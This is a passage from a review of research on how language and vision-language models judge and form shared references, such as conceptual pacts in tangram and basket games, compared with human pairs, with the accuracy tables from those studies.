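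For 13,077 expressions referring to landmarks, annotators had recorded separately what the speaker and the listener took the words to mean. The two agreed in 72.1% of cases. In most of the rest, the listener had not yet settled on a landmark, and in 239 cases the two had different landmarks in mind. The models read the conversation and answered whether the speakers currently had the same landmark in mind. They did not take part in the task themselves, so the study doesn't show how they would behave if their own map differed from someone else's.

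The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was right in each situation.

| Information besides the conversation | Same landmark | Not yet settled | Different landmarks | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% | 72.7% |
| Guide's map only | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% | 79.1% |
| Follower's map only | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% | 79.4% |
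| Written list of differences | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% |
| Blank images | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 18.4% |

The model answered "yes" more often with the maps, even when the speakers had not reached an understanding. Li and colleagues conclude that it confuses what the speakers could share with what they have established by talking. A written list of the differences had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to vision.

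With both maps, the model answered "yes" almost exactly as often as there was true agreement, so it was not too optimistic overall. However, it had trouble telling cases of agreement from cases of non-agreement. Its total accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 72.1% for always answering "yes". The maps did help somewhat, raising the model's accuracy from 63% to 67% when agreement and non-agreement were weighted equally.

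Among the other models, maps also made Qwen3-VL-2B and two Gemma models answer "yes" more often, but made Qwen3-VL-4B answer "yes" less often. All five models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Larger models that reason may do better.

### Is success enough?

Carmeli and colleagues judge a language only by whether the receiver finds the right image, which lets them study messages that nobody else can read. As a general view of communication, this would mean that successful coordination is enough. The opposing view is that messages are grounded only if the parties use them to track the same things in the world. Agents that succeed on random noise are communicating under the first view, but their messages are not grounded under the second.

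Human conversation is a good test of both views, because people also invent names as they talk. In *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark described how two speakers form a *conceptual pact*, a temporary, shared way of seeing an object. Unlike the ordinary meaning of a word, the pact is specific to those two speakers, and either can propose a change.

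In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li, Brennan and colleagues (2026) observed people forming pacts about what to call a picture. One person described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and a partner tried to arrange the same pictures in that order. Over four rounds, human pairs rose from 80% to over 90% accuracy while using fewer and fewer words. By the third round, one pair was calling a certain basket the "scary rodent".

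On a strict version of the grounding view, a name must describe a property the object really has. That would rule out a normal human pact, since there is no rodent in the picture. The name works because both partners can see the resemblance, but outsiders may not see it. Li and colleagues cite work from 1989 in which people who overheard such conversations understood less than the people taking part. So a language may be grounded even if outsiders find it hard to follow, whether people or models invented it.

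Pacts, the names people agree on for things, are also evidence against the view that successful communication is enough to show shared concepts. If "scary rodent" were just an arbitrary label for one basket, it would not help people identify another. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that these names do carry over to new things, which a score on the original pictures would not show.

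Success with one partner may not carry over to another either. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangram figures to each other, five times each, and told them after every turn whether they had succeeded.

| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
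| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe the arrangement of triangles and squares. People can see those shapes as well as the model can, so the mixed pairs did not fail because they lacked common things to talk about. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, its descriptions became as short as people's and accuracy rose slightly, but mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs. The researchers conclude that partners also need similar tendencies in how they interpret a description. Tracking the same things is apparently not enough if each partner sees a different likeness in them.

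Two copies of a model may agree on words without forming a pact. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs in another tangram game. They also made artificial pairs by matching rounds from different conversations that were about the same figure and at a similar stage. If partners use the same words because of their shared history, real pairs should have more words in common than artificial ones. Human pairs did, and the difference grew as the game went on. For GPT-5, word overlap was near its maximum in both kinds of pair, with no detectable difference, because the agents were all the same model.

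Still, GPT-5 can learn from a shared history, since the rise from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game must have come from something the agents learned while playing. Wang and colleagues measured which words the agents used, but two agents could keep using the same words while getting better at working out which figure those words referred to.

In the basket game, by contrast, the accuracy of paired GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92% to 77% over four rounds. To find out why, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) reran the game with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. They let the agents see the pictures from earlier rounds, and accuracy was high throughout, so the earlier decline may have been partly a memory problem. When asked only for informative but concise descriptions, the agents remained wordy. When told to shorten and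 reuse descriptions, GPT-5.5 cut its total wording by 76%, repeated its names exactly and reached 97.5% accuracy in the final round.

People normally shorten a name only once they trust each other to follow, so a short name is evidence that they understand each other. GPT-5.5 shortened its names because the instructions required it, so names such as "bunny red eye" are not the same evidence, even though they look just like human pacts. In some of the less successful sessions, agents settled on "dark round basket" without agreeing which of several dark round baskets it meant.
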